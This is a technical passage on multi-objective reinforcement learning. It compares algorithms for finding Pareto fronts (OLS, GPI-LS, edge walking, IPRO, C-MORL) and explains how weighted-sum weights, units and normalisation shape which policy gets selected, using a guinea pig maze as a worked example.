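Checking the corners is enough because the true envelope V* is convex. Between two neighbouring corners, the envelope of the stored vectors is a straight line. Subtracting a straight line from a convex function leaves a convex function, so the gap between the two envelopes is convex there. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so the gap is largest at a corner. With three or more objectives, the intervals become regions with flat sides, and the gap is again largest at a corner. If the solver finds no better policy at any corner, there is none at any other weight vector.

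The calculation in step 3 uses the earlier solves as limits. If the best score at some weight vector w′ was V*(w′), then no policy has a value vector v with w′·v above V*(w′). At a new corner w, OLS finds the highest w·v that respects all these limits, which is a small linear program. The possible improvement is the difference between this optimistic score and the best score already known. (The published algorithm divides the difference by the optimistic score, so that the tolerance is a percentage.)

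In the guinea pig's maze, the search takes five solves:

| Solve | Hay weight h | Best score known | Highest score still possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | no limit yet | Stash 1 |
| 2 | 0 | none | no limit yet | Stash 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Stash 3, scoring 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.68 | Nothing better |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.68 | Nothing better |

The first two solves show that no stash gives more than 1 of hay or more than 1 of carrot. A stash worth (1, 1) is still possible, so the corner at 0.5 could be worth as much as 1. The third solve finds stash 3 there and shows that hay and carrot never add up to more than 1.2. The best possible vector at h = 0.6 is then (1, 0.2), which scores 0.68, and by symmetry the same bound holds at h = 0.4. Anyone who could accept a loss of 0.08 could stop here. The last two solves find nothing better, and none of the five returns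 stash 4.

Finding each of the n vectors in the coverage set takes one solve, and confirming each corner that remains at the end takes another. With two objectives there are n − 1 corners, for a total of 2n − 1 solves. With three objectives there are about 2n corners. For d objectives, the bound that Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek cite grows as n^⌊d/2⌋, so it is quadratic for four or five objectives and cubic for six.

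Their experiments concern teams of agents that choose one joint action, which is a simpler problem than a MOMDP but has the same kind of coverage set. With two objectives and 110 agents, OLS found the exact set, which averaged 44.5 vectors, in 71 seconds. Allowing a loss of up to 1% cut the time to 1.3 seconds and the set to 5.5 vectors.

This works less well with more objectives. For teams of 25 agents, the exact set grew from 11 vectors with two objectives to 69 with three and 295 with four. A tolerance of 10% reduced the set from 11 vectors to 3 with two objectives, but only from 295 to 222 with four. With five objectives, OLS was slower than an exact inner loop method even with this tolerance.

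### Solvers that make mistakes

OLS is exact if the solver is exact, and if the solver is always within ε of the best score, so is the final set. A neural network trained by trial and error is not guaranteed to be exact or to stay within ε. Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran OLS with deep Q-networks, which use a neural network in place of the table of Q-values. They calculated the possible improvements as if every earlier policy had been optimal. These estimates can still be used to rank the corners, but they are no longer true upper bounds.

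They also shortened training by starting each network from the one trained at the nearest earlier weight vector, since similar weights tend to have similar best policies. On a version of Deep Sea Treasure with all ten policies on the convex hull, copying everything except the last layer worked better than copying the whole network. When the copied network already represented an optimal policy, full copying made the errors noticeably larger. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) applies the method to electricity networks.

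Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* that the upper bounds OLS uses to rank its corners are often far too optimistic, so OLS may spend its training on corners where there is little to gain. In the maze, the bounds allowed a gain of 0.5 on the third solve, which gained only 0.1, and 0.08 on the last two, which gained nothing. Undertrained policies cause the opposite error. If a solve returns a poor policy, OLS treats its low score as a limit on all other policies, which makes nearby corners look less promising than they are.

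Their algorithm, GPI-LS, ranks corners by an improvement that is certain to be available. It relies on generalised policy improvement (GPI), a way to combine old policies into a new one without further training. Suppose the agent has learned policies π₁ to πₙ and stored a vector of action values q for each. Given new weights w, it takes in each state s the action a that achieves

max over a and i of w·q^{πᵢ}(s, a).

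In each state, the combined policy takes the action chosen by whichever old policy would do best from there on. Barreto and colleagues proved that the combined policy scores at least as well as every policy it draws on.

It can also score better. In the previous section's worked backup, the agent landed in state X or state Y with equal probability. Suppose it has learned two policies. One takes (0, 1) in X and (0.6, 0.6) in Y, for an average of (0.3, 0.8). The other takes (1, 0) in both states. Both score 0.533 at a hay weight of about 0.53, so this is a corner weight. At that weight, GPI follows the second policy in X and the first in Y. The combination averages (0.8, 0.3) and scores 0.567, so training at this corner will gain at least 0.033. In this example, the combined policy happens to be the best one available.

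GPI-LS calculates this guaranteed gain for every corner and trains at the one where it is largest, starting from the best policy it already has for those weights. It marks a corner as done only when the solver reports that training there has finished, so it can return to a half-trained policy later. A corner with a guaranteed gain of zero may still be useful, so the algorithm has to finish training at every corner before it stops. The ranking affects how quickly the set improves.

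For finite MOMDPs, Alegre and colleagues prove that GPI-LS finds an exact convex coverage set in finitely many rounds if the finished policies are optimal. If they are only within ε of optimal, no user with linear utility loses more than ε. There is also a bound for a user who arrives before training is complete. The loss is at most

2(r_max·D + δ) / (1 − γ),

where r_max is the length of the longest reward vector, D is the distance from the user's weights to the nearest trained weights, and δ is the largest error in the trained policies' action values. This is reassuring in principle but loose in practice. With γ = 0.99, rewards of length at most 1, perfect policies and a distance of 0.1, the bound allows a loss of 20 when no return can exceed 100.

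The measured losses were much smaller. On Deep Sea Treasure, with only 4,000 learning steps per round, GPI-LS brought the worst loss over all weights close to zero. SFOLS, an OLS-based algorithm from *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022), settled on a suboptimal set because it kept adding undertrained policies. The results were similar on Minecart, where a cart collects two kinds of ore and tries to save fuel. On a hopping robot with two objectives, GPI-LS also beat PGMORL, a method that evolves a population of policies, even though PGMORL's agents could take ten times as many steps. These comparisons clearly favour GPI-LS, but OLS should do worst when learning steps are tightly limited, as they were on Deep Sea Treasure.

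### Walking from one policy to its neighbours

The methods so far all solve or train again for each new weight vector. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, need to solve only once. They consider all stationary policies, including stochastic ones, in a finite MOMDP where every state has some chance of being the starting state. The achievable value vectors then form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each vertex is the value vector of a deterministic policy. Their main theorem is that the policies at the two ends of an edge almost always choose different actions in only one state.

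The reason is that some weight vector makes the policies at both ends of an edge optimal, and no policy whose value vector lies off the edge. Suppose the two policies differed in two states. Under those weights, both actions would be optimal in each of the two states, so switching the action in only one state would also give an optimal policy. The two policies made this way would have value vectors on the edge too. Four vectors fall on one line only by coincidence, and the theorem's "almost always" means that such coincidences have probability zero if the rewards and transition probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous range. Test problems often have round numbers and symmetric layouts, which make these coincidences more likely.

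The four hull vectors from the worked backup show the pattern, if X and Y are treated as two equally likely starting states:

| Value vector | Choice in X | Choice in Y | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | |
| (0.8, 0.3) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.6) | Y |
| (0.3, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) | X |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Y |

The algorithm starts by solving the problem once for any weight vector with only positive weights, which gives one vertex of the front. It then evaluates every policy that differs from this one in a single state and discards the dominated ones. It builds a small convex hull around the current vertex from the value vectors of the remaining policies. For example, suppose the current vertex is (1, 0) and changing one choice leads to (0.8, 0.3) or (0.5, 0.5). Moving to (0.8, 0.3) gains 1.5 units of the second objective for each unit lost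 of the first, while (0.5, 0.5) gains only 1, so the edge leads to (0.8, 0.3).

The algorithm keeps the faces of this local hull that contain the vertex and are optimal for some strictly positive weights. Li and colleagues prove that these are exactly the faces of the Pareto front that contain the vertex. The algorithm then adds the other vertices of these faces to a queue and repeats the process from each. Because the front is connected, this process finds all of it.

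The output includes vertices, edges and faces, so it also describes the stochastic policies on the front. OLS returns only the vertices. With two objectives, joining neighbouring vertices with straight lines recovers the rest of the front, but with three or more, it is harder to work out which vertices share a face. This front is the surface of a convex solid, so it excludes deterministic policies that lie beneath the surface, such as stash 4.

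For N vertices, OLS needs at least N solves. The edge walk needs one solve and about N·S(A − 1) policy evaluations, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Evaluating a policy takes much less computation than finding the best one, but the edge walk needs many evaluations. Each vertex has 48 neighbours with 8 states and 7 actions, and 9,000 with 1,000 states and 10 actions. Reusing calculations would help, since neighbouring policies are so similar. In the published tests, which use MOMDPs with at most 8 states, the edge walk recovered every face correctly, and its running time grew much more slowly than that of OLS. It also needs the transition probabilities and rewards in advance, and Li and colleagues leave the case where an agent must estimate them to future work.

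### Dividing up the space of returns

*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) introduces Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which searches without weight vectors. It uses a solver to find a Pareto-optimal policy that exceeds a given minimum on every objective. The list of minimums is called a referent.

Either answer narrows the search. If the solver returns a policy with value vector v, IPRO can discard every vector that v dominates. It can also discard every vector that is higher than v on all objectives, because v is Pareto-optimal and so no such vector is achievable. If the solver finds nothing, IPRO discards everything above the referent. The search begins with a box that must contain the whole front and ends when the unexplored parts are smaller than a chosen tolerance.

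In the maze, maximising each objective separately gives stashes 1 and 2, and the box runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The search then proceeds like this:

| Hay must exceed | Carrot must exceed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Stash 3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | Stash 4 |
| 0 | 0.6 | Nothing |
| 0.7 | 0 | Nothing |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Nothing |

The second request finds stash 4, which no weight vector can select. Throughout the search, IPRO maintains an upper bound on how far any undiscovered Pareto-optimal vector can be from the nearest one found. Before the last request, for example, any remaining vector must lie between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.6). It could improve on stash 3 by at most 0.1 of hay, so a user with a tolerance of 0.1 could skip the request.

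With a reliable solver and a positive tolerance, IPRO reaches the required accuracy in finitely many requests. If the tolerance divides the range of each of d objectives into k parts, IPRO needs at most kᵈ − (k − 1)ᵈ requests. For k = 10, the maximum is 19 requests with two objectives, 271 with three and 3,439 with four.

How hard each request is depends on the policies allowed. If stochastic policies are acceptable and the MOMDP is finite and known, a constrained MDP solver can answer in polynomial time. For deterministic policies that may use memory, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Röpke and colleagues therefore train neural networks to maximise

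min over j of λⱼ(vⱼ − rⱼ) + ρ Σⱼ λⱼ(vⱼ − rⱼ),

where r is now the referent, λⱼ rescales objective j to a common range, and ρ is a small number. The first term rewards the objective with the smallest margin over its minimum. In the first request above, it gives stash 3 a score of 0.6 and stash 4 a score of 0.4. The second term breaks ties, so that (1, 2) beats (1, 1). Training can fail to find a policy that exists, which would make IPRO discard part of the front by mistake. If a later result exposes the error, IPRO goes back and corrects its record, but an error that no later result exposes will remain.

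The experiments used three standard learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN) as solvers. The table shows the distance between each method's final set and the Pareto-optimal vector it missed by the most, averaged over five runs. Lower is better, and zero means the set missed no Pareto-optimal vectors.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure, 2 objectives | Minecart, 3 objectives | Reacher, 4 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
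| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.50 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning, which both assume linear utility, do badly on Deep Sea Treasure, where part of the front lies off the convex hull, and best on Minecart, whose designers made the front convex. Pareto Conditioned Networks, which take a desired return as input, were designed for environments without randomness. With the right solver, IPRO is the only method in the table that does reasonably well on all three tasks. On Reacher, a robot arm task, its error is five times as large with DQN as with A2C. IPRO also needed more experience than the other methods because it learns one policy at a time. Nobody knows the true fronts for certain,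 so the errors are relative to the best vectors that any of the methods found.

### Larger problems

Two recent methods give up some of these guarantees to handle robots with continuous movements and tasks with many objectives. One is C-MORL, which Liu, Xu and colleagues present in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It first trains a handful of policies, typically six, at fixed weights. It then selects the policies with the most empty space around them on the front. For each objective in turn, it trains each selected policy to raise that objective while constraining the others to stay above a set fraction of their current values, such as 90%. Because these limits move with the policy, repeated steps can take it far along the front. The paper proves that stricter limits yield Pareto-optimal policies, but doesn't use them in practice because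 they take a lot of computation and may exclude good policies.

The running time grows in proportion to the number of objectives. On a building-heating task with nine objectives, GPI-LS and PGMORL failed to finish within 100 hours. Of the methods that finished, C-MORL had the highest expected utility (the average score over many weight vectors), at 3,500 compared with 3,460 for the runner-up.

C-MORL achieved the largest hypervolume on all ten benchmarks and the highest expected utility on nine. In expected utility, it beat GPI-LS by 478 to 367 on a two-objective humanoid robot, 256 to 233 on a two-objective hopper, and only 429 to 428 on a four-legged robot. On Minecart, GPI-LS was slightly ahead. C-MORL could in principle use its constraints to find policies below the convex hull, as IPRO does. But it then assigns each user the stored policy with the highest weighted sum, so it would never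 choose one of these.

*Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Che and colleagues, 2025) describes a method closer to the edge walk. It trains one policy per objective to reach the ends of the front. From each end it alternates between two kinds of update. One improves all the other objectives at the expense of the one it started from, and the other improves every objective at once to get back to the front. The method saves the undominated policies along the way, then trains new starting policies in the largest gaps and tracks outwards from those. Zhao and colleagues justify the small steps by the theorem that neighbouring policies differ in one state. That theorem applies to finite MOMDPs, so it is only an analogy for robots with continuous states and actions, and the method is not guaranteed to cover the front.

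They compared front tracking with PGMORL and a related evolutionary method, PA2D-MORL, on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. Both of those methods learn with PPO, which discards its experience after each update. Front tracking also works with TD7, a newer algorithm that reuses stored experience. The table gives the hypervolumes for five of the tasks, each on its own scale.

| Task | PGMORL | PA2D-MORL | Tracking with PPO | Tracking with TD7 |
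|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3.04 | 3.09 | 3.10 | 3.51 |
| Swimmer | 3.46 | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.54 |
| Ant | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 7.14 |
| Hopper, 2 objectives | 3.16 | 3.18 | 3.37 | 3.68 |
| Hopper, 3 objectives | 7.63 | 6.73 | 7.58 | 9.61 |

Tracking with TD7 gave the best result on every task and used 78% fewer steps on average than the evolutionary methods. Tracking with PPO is a fairer test of tracking itself, because the competitors use the same learning algorithm. Its hypervolumes were about equal to theirs, except on Ant, where it reached only half of PA2D-MORL's. It used 67% fewer steps, so tracking does seem to reduce the experience needed. The better fronts come mostly from TD7. On Ant, replacing PPO with TD7 raised the hypervolume about seventeenfold.

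## How weight vectors divide among policies

Most of these methods use weights to build a set of policies. If a user then chooses from that set by stating weights, the policy they get depends on how the possible weight vectors divide among the policies. We assume for now that the solver is exact, meaning it returns a policy with the highest possible w·V for every weight vector. Any surprising result then comes from the weights and not from poor training.

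### Exchange rates, not shares

In *A Novel Adaptive Weight Selection Algorithm for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Brys and colleagues describe an engineer who wants the routing in a wireless sensor network to focus 60% on low packet latency and 40% on saving energy. They warn that the natural choice of weights, 0.6 and 0.4, does not guarantee a policy with that focus.

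In a weighted sum, the weights set an exchange rate between the objectives. With weights (0.6, 0.4), one unit of V₁ adds as much to the score as 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 units of V₂. The solver increases V₁ as long as each additional unit reduces V₂ by less than 1.5 units, so where it stops depends on the trade-offs available along the front. A weight of 0.6 does not mean a 60% focus on the first objective, and it is unclear what such a focus would mean when latency is measured in milliseconds and energy in joules.

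On a smooth front, it stops where the slope equals −w₁/w₂. Here are three fronts that all run from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with the point that the weights (0.6, 0.4) select on each:

| Front | Selected value vector | First objective's share of V₁ + V₂ |
|---|---|---|
| V₁² + V₂² = 1 | (0.83, 0.55) | 60% |
| V₂ = 1 − V₁⁴ | (0.72, 0.73) | 50% |
| V₁ + V₂ = 1 | (1, 0) | 100% |

The first front is a quarter circle with slope −V₁/V₂, so the solver stops where V₁ is 1.5 times V₂. The values have the same ratio as the weights only because the front is a circle. The second front has slope −4V₁³, which reaches −1.5 at V₁ ≈ 0.72, where V₁ is slightly less than V₂ even though the user gave the first objective the larger weight. On the straight line, each unit increase in V₁ reduces V₂ by one unit, so the solver increases V₁ until V₂ reaches zero.

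A user who wanted V₁ and V₂ in the ratio 60 to 40 on the second front would need weights of about (0.69, 0.31). Calculating these weights requires the equation of the front, which users rarely have.

### Regions and jumps

In a finite MOMDP, a finite set of policies contains a best policy for every weight vector, and each policy in the set is best over some region of weights. These regions are convex because the condition w·V^π ≥ w·V is linear in w, so a policy that is best at two weight vectors is also best at every weight vector on the line segment between them. As the weights change, the selected value vector therefore stays constant inside a region and jumps at its edge.

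With two objectives, it is easy to calculate where the edges are. Let A and B be neighbouring policies, with A higher on the first objective. They tie when the weight on the first objective is

h = (B₂ − A₂) / [(B₂ − A₂) + (A₁ − B₁)].

For stash 1 at (1, 0) and stash 3 at (0.6, 0.6), this gives 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6, the edge found earlier. The width of a policy's region depends on how sharply the front bends between it and its neighbours, not on how many people would like it. Stash 3 is the best choice for hay weights between 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of the range. If it held (0.52, 0.52), its region would shrink to 0.48–0.52, or 4% of the range. At (0.5, 0.5) it would be best only at a single weight. A compromise with slightly smaller amounts is much harder to select, although a user who wanted a balanced diet might be almost as happy with it.

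The jumps look alarming. At h = 0.6 the guinea pig gains 0.4 of hay and loses all 0.6 of its carrot. But if a user's utility really is linear, a jump costs very little. Suppose the true weights are w, with best value vector V, and the user states w′ by mistake and receives V′. Since V′ is optimal at w′, we have w′·V′ ≥ w′·V, and rearranging gives

w·V − w·V′ ≤ (w − w′)·(V − V′).

The utility lost is at most the error in the reported weight times the size of the jump. A guinea pig with a true hay weight of 0.59 that reports 0.61 ends up at stash 1, which changes its diet completely but lowers its utility only from 0.60 to 0.59.

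Jumps between policies are mostly a problem for people whose weights are not exchange rates. Someone who moves a slider from 0.59 to 0.61 to get a little more hay did not mean to give up carrots. It doesn't help them that the loss in w·V is small, because they don't care about w·V.

### The effect of units

Exchange rates depend on units. Suppose the experimenter starts counting carrot in units a tenth the size, so that every carrot reward is ten times larger. The food is the same, but the weight regions move:

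| Carrot reward | Stash 2, carrot only | Stash 3, both | Stash 1, hay only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Ten times larger | 0 to 0.87 | 0.87 to 0.94 | 0.94 to 1 |
| Ten times smaller | 0 to 0.06 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.13 to 1 |

Equal weights selected the compromise with the original rewards, but they select carrot only when the carrot rewards are larger and hay only when the carrot rewards are smaller. In both cases, the range of weights that selects the compromise also narrows from 0.2 to about 0.07, so a coarse set of trial weights is more likely to miss it.

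No policy has appeared or disappeared. A user who knows about the change can convert the old hay weight h into a new one h′ by

h′ / (1 − h′) = c · h / (1 − h),

where c is the factor that multiplied the carrot reward. This is as routine as converting a price per kilo into a price per gram, if the user thinks of weights as prices. If they think of them as degrees of importance, there is nothing to convert, since hay is no less important than it was yesterday.

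The discount factor affects the scale of an objective, as the choice of units does. In Deep Sea Treasure, the agent receives a time penalty on every move but collects treasure only once, at the end. A treasure collected on the 20th move counts for 14% of its face value with a discount factor of 0.9, and 83% with 0.99. An engineer who changes the discount factor to stabilise training therefore also changes the trade-off between treasure and time that a given set of weights represents.

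### Searching for narrow regions

In *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé mapped how unevenly weights divide among policies in three small test worlds, while looking for a better way to choose trial weights.

Their method is a tree search. With two objectives, it first solves the problem at weights 0 and 1. If the two policies have different returns, it solves the problem at the midpoint, which splits the interval in two. It keeps splitting every interval whose ends gave different policies, finishing all intervals of one size before moving to the next. An interval whose ends agree needs no further work, because weight regions are convex.

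With three objectives, two weights determine the third, so the intervals become squares and each split requires 5 new solves. With four objectives, the squares become cubes and each split requires 19. In general, splitting a cell for m objectives takes 3^(m−1) − 2^(m−1) new solves, which grows quickly with m.

In the maze, this search would find stash 3 on its third solve, as OLS does. But the tree search only checks whether two policies are the same. It lacks the upper bounds that let OLS stop after five solves, so it would keep halving the intervals around 0.4 and 0.6 forever.

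The first test world, Bountiful Sea Treasure, is a version of Deep Sea Treasure with larger rewards for most treasures, so that all ten Pareto-optimal policies lie on the convex hull. The second, Resource world, is adapted from Barrett and Narayanan's grid. An agent can bring home gold, gems, both or nothing, and its objectives are gold, gems and time. The third adds a pressure objective to the first world and still has ten policies to find. The submarine receives a penalty equal to its depth on every move, so it should stay in shallow water as long as possible before diving.

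| World | Objectives | Policies | Random weights | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bountiful Sea Treasure | 2 | 10 | 8 after 1,000 solves | All 10 in under 100 solves |
| Resource world | 3 | 4 | More than 50 solves on average | All 4 in 5 solves |
| Bountiful Sea Treasure with pressure | 3 | 10 | Only some of the 10 | All 10, after many more solves |

In the two-objective sea world, one policy covers a large part of the weight range and the others share the rest. Units are probably part of the reason, since the treasure axis of the published front runs to 200 and the time axis only to 20.

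The Resource world result is a bit odd. Van Moffaert and colleagues describe its four weight regions as large, but if each covered at least 10% of the weight space, fifty random draws would miss any given region less than 1% of the time. Either one region covers less than 10% or the learning did not always converge.

In the world with pressure, the extreme case, a single policy is best for 95% of the weight space. The other regions appear in a close-up of the corner where one weight is above 0.9. Van Moffaert and colleagues tried every weight vector on a grid with steps of 0.001, about half a million in all, and found only 7 of the 10 policies. A user of such a system could move the weight sliders for a long time without changing the policy.

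Even the tree search sometimes assigned weight vectors near the edges to the wrong policy, because learning there had not always fully converged. This is expected, since two policies score almost the same near an edge and are hard to tell apart.

The paper also maps the weights under Chebyshev scalarisation, the distance-based alternative to the weighted sum. In the two-objective world, each policy had a single interval of linear weights, but with Chebyshev weights most policies' intervals broke into fragments scattered across the range, and the same weights could give different policies in different runs. A search that splits intervals relies on a stable link between weights and policies, so it did poorly, finding on average about 7 of the 10 policies in the world with pressure.

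Van Moffaert and colleagues blame the non-linear metric for this, which seems only partly right. The learner applied the metric separately to its estimates in each state, which does not guarantee a policy that is best from the start state. A 2026 engineering comparison, described below, found that the selected point can move smoothly with the weights when the same kind of metric is optimised directly on a known front. The fragments therefore more likely come from combining Chebyshev scalarisation with Q-learning than from the scalarisation alone.

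### Even weights, uneven outcomes

The usual way to explore a front is to try evenly spaced weights. On the front V₂ = 1 − V₁⁴ this gives:

| Weight on V₁ | V₁ | V₂ | Distance from the previous point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
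| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the weight from 0.7 to 0.8 moves the outcome more than six times as far as raising it from 0.2 to 0.3, and raising it beyond 0.8 has no effect. The weight determines the slope of the front at the selected point, so the same change in weight moves the outcome further where the front is straighter. A polytope is the limiting case because its edges are perfectly straight and it bends only at its vertices. The outcome stays at one vertex over a range of weights, then jumps to the next when the weight passes the value that matches the slope of the edge between them.

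Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, use the same curve as a test case and call this rate of movement the traversal speed. To correct for it, their algorithm starts with evenly spaced weights, measures the distances between neighbouring outcomes, and adds them up to estimate how far along the front each weight's outcome lies. It then picks new weights whose outcomes should be equally far apart on the front, solves again and repeats.

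On Deep Sea Treasure, with the front smoothed by a penalty for departing from a reference policy, evenly spaced weights left the longest gap between neighbouring outcomes 17 times the shortest. The correction reduced that ratio to 1.45. On Fishwood, where an agent divides its time between fishing and collecting wood, the ratio started at only 1.75 and fell to 1.12. Evenly spaced weights can therefore work reasonably well, but it is hard to know in advance whether they will. Jiang and colleagues also let a user name a position along the front, such as a quarter of the way from one end, and have the algorithm find the weight, which is arguably closer to what people think a slider does.

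The problem persists with more objectives. With three, the weights fill a triangle and the front is a surface. *SURFACE* (Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen, 2026) shows that equal areas of the triangle generally correspond to unequal areas of the surface. A designer who samples weights evenly to represent a varied population of users therefore gets policies crowded into some parts of the front.

Engineers outside reinforcement learning have known most of this for decades. In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) explain geometrically why weighted sums reach every part of a two-objective front only if the front is convex. The camera-network study discussed next also credits them with the point that choosing weights that give evenly spaced outcomes requires already knowing the shape of the front.

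A year later Das and Dennis published an alternative called normal-boundary intersection. With two objectives, it draws a line between the outcomes that are best for each objective alone, marks evenly spaced points on it, and searches outwards from each point at a right angle to the line until it reaches the front. On V₂ = 1 − V₁⁴, the halfway point leads to (0.72, 0.72). They prove that the method does not depend on the relative scales of the objectives and that evenly spaced points give evenly distributed outcomes, unlike evenly spaced weights in a weighted sum. However, each search is a constrained problem, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can't solve it as it stands.

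The 60/40 example comes from a study of networks of smart cameras that track moving objects and hand them over to one another by auction. The network should track objects with high confidence and send few auction invitations, which use energy. Each camera learns which of six strategies to use for advertising its auctions, and all the cameras share one weight vector. Van Moffaert and colleagues compared nine ways of choosing 50 weights, using 11 simulated layouts and footage from a real network.

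Evenly spaced weights left parts of the front empty. The best method found the two neighbouring weights whose outcomes were furthest apart, measured by the area of the rectangle between them, and tried the weight halfway between. Its outcomes were the most evenly spread of the nine methods in 10 of the 12 scenarios, and more evenly spread than those from evenly spaced weights in all 12. Its gain in hypervolume over evenly spaced weights was smaller, at 11% in the first scenario and between 0.7% and 3% in ten others. In the remaining scenario, evenly spaced weights did better. They may have stayed this close because there were fifty of them, which is quite a lot for two objectives.

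Another of the nine methods chose the weight at which two neighbouring outcomes tie, the same corner weight that OLS uses, but it stalled on the real footage. OLS needs an accurate solver, and the cameras are not accurate solvers. Each camera also maximises a weighted sum of its own rewards, while the study measures tracking and invitations across the whole network, so the right trade-off for a camera may not be right for the network. The results show that uneven coverage causes problems in practice, but they can't separate the effect of the front's shape from that of the interactions between cameras.

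### Normalisation

The standard remedy is to rescale each objective before applying the weights, usually by subtracting its worst value on the front and dividing by the difference between best and worst, so that it runs from 0 to 1. This solves the problem of units. If the carrot reward is ten times larger, so is its range, and equal weights select stash 3 again after the division.

But the weights now depend on which other policies are available. Take a guinea pig with a hay weight of 0.55. In the original maze it gets the compromise, stash 3. Now the experimenter adds a stash with reward (0, 2), which doubles the range of the carrot objective. After normalisation the scores are:

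| Stash | Reward | Normalised reward | Score at h = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.55 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.23 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.47 |
| New | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 0.45 |

Stash 1 has the highest score. Adding a stash with more carrot has made the animal choose one with no carrot. Without normalisation, it would have chosen the new stash, with a score of 0.9. Weights on normalised objectives are still exchange rates, but between percentages of each objective's range, and that range changes whenever someone finds a more extreme policy.

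The ranges must also be found. With two objectives, optimizing each one alone gives the two ends of the front, provided ties are broken in favor of the other objective, and these ends give the best and worst values of each objective. With three or more, the worst value of an objective on the front may belong to a policy that optimizing each objective alone doesn't find.

The choice of normalisation affects the result. Williams and Cai (2024), in *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems*, review a study in which researchers ranked Serbian banks with several standard decision methods. The methods produced different rankings, which the researchers attributed to how each method normalises and combines the criteria. Williams and Cai also describe a study of investment portfolios by Grodzevich and Romanko, in which the choice of normalisation affected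 how efficiently the search found the desired portfolios.

Normalisation also doesn't remove the effect of the front's shape. All three fronts in the first table above already run from 0 to 1 on both objectives, but the same weights gave shares of 60%, 50% and 100%.

Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tested this without any training, on curves with known equations. Both criteria run from 0 to 1, and lower is better, as with an aircraft part's mass and drag. On a front that weighted sums can reach in full, Frommann tried 99 evenly spaced weights from 0.01 to 0.99, sorted the selected points into ten bins, and found that they clustered at the ends of the front.

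The weights divide unevenly among the policies on this front. The front's equation gives a slope that runs from −8/3 at one end to −1/3 at the other, so any weight on the first criterion up to 0.25 selects one end, and any weight above about 0.73 selects the other. Those two ranges contain 52 of the 99 weights. On a second front, which bends the other way, linear weights selected only the two ends, while Chebyshev weights selected points spread over almost the entire curve.

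On the first front, normalisation makes equal weights select about (0.39, 0.36), close to the balanced point where both criteria are 0.37. This doesn't carry over to fronts of other shapes. On V₂ = 1 − V₁⁴, for example, equal weights select (0.63, 0.84). Normalising is worth doing because it removes an arbitrary effect of units, but the user still can't tell from a weight of 0.6 where on the front the selected policy will be.

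### What raising a weight guarantees

Weights do guarantee a direction. Let V be the best value vector at w, and V′ the best at w′. Each is at least as good as the other under its own weights:

w·V ≥ w·V′ and w′·V′ ≥ w′·V.

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

(w′ − w)·(V′ − V) ≥ 0.

On the whole, then, the returns move in the same direction as the weights. To get a statement about a single objective, notice that the argument never used the fact that weights sum to one. Add an amount δ > 0 to the first weight and leave the others alone. The difference w′ − w is then zero except in its first entry, and the inequality reduces to

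δ(V′₁ − V₁) ≥ 0.

If the first weight rises by δ and the others stay fixed, the best policy's return on the first objective cannot fall. Dividing all the weights by 1 + δ makes them sum to one again without changing which policy is best. The first weight is then higher than it was originally, and the others are all lower by the same proportion. So raising one weight while keeping the ratios of the others never lowers the return on that objective. With two objectives there is only one other weight, so the condition on ratios always holds. Jiang and colleagues prove this two-objective case in *SURF* using the same pair of inequalities.

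The guarantee holds for any set of policies and any shape of front, as long as the solver finds the best policy in the set at each weight vector, which trained networks often fail to do. But it is quite weak, because changing the weights might leave the return the same, as happens everywhere inside a weight region, or might move it from one end of the front to the other.

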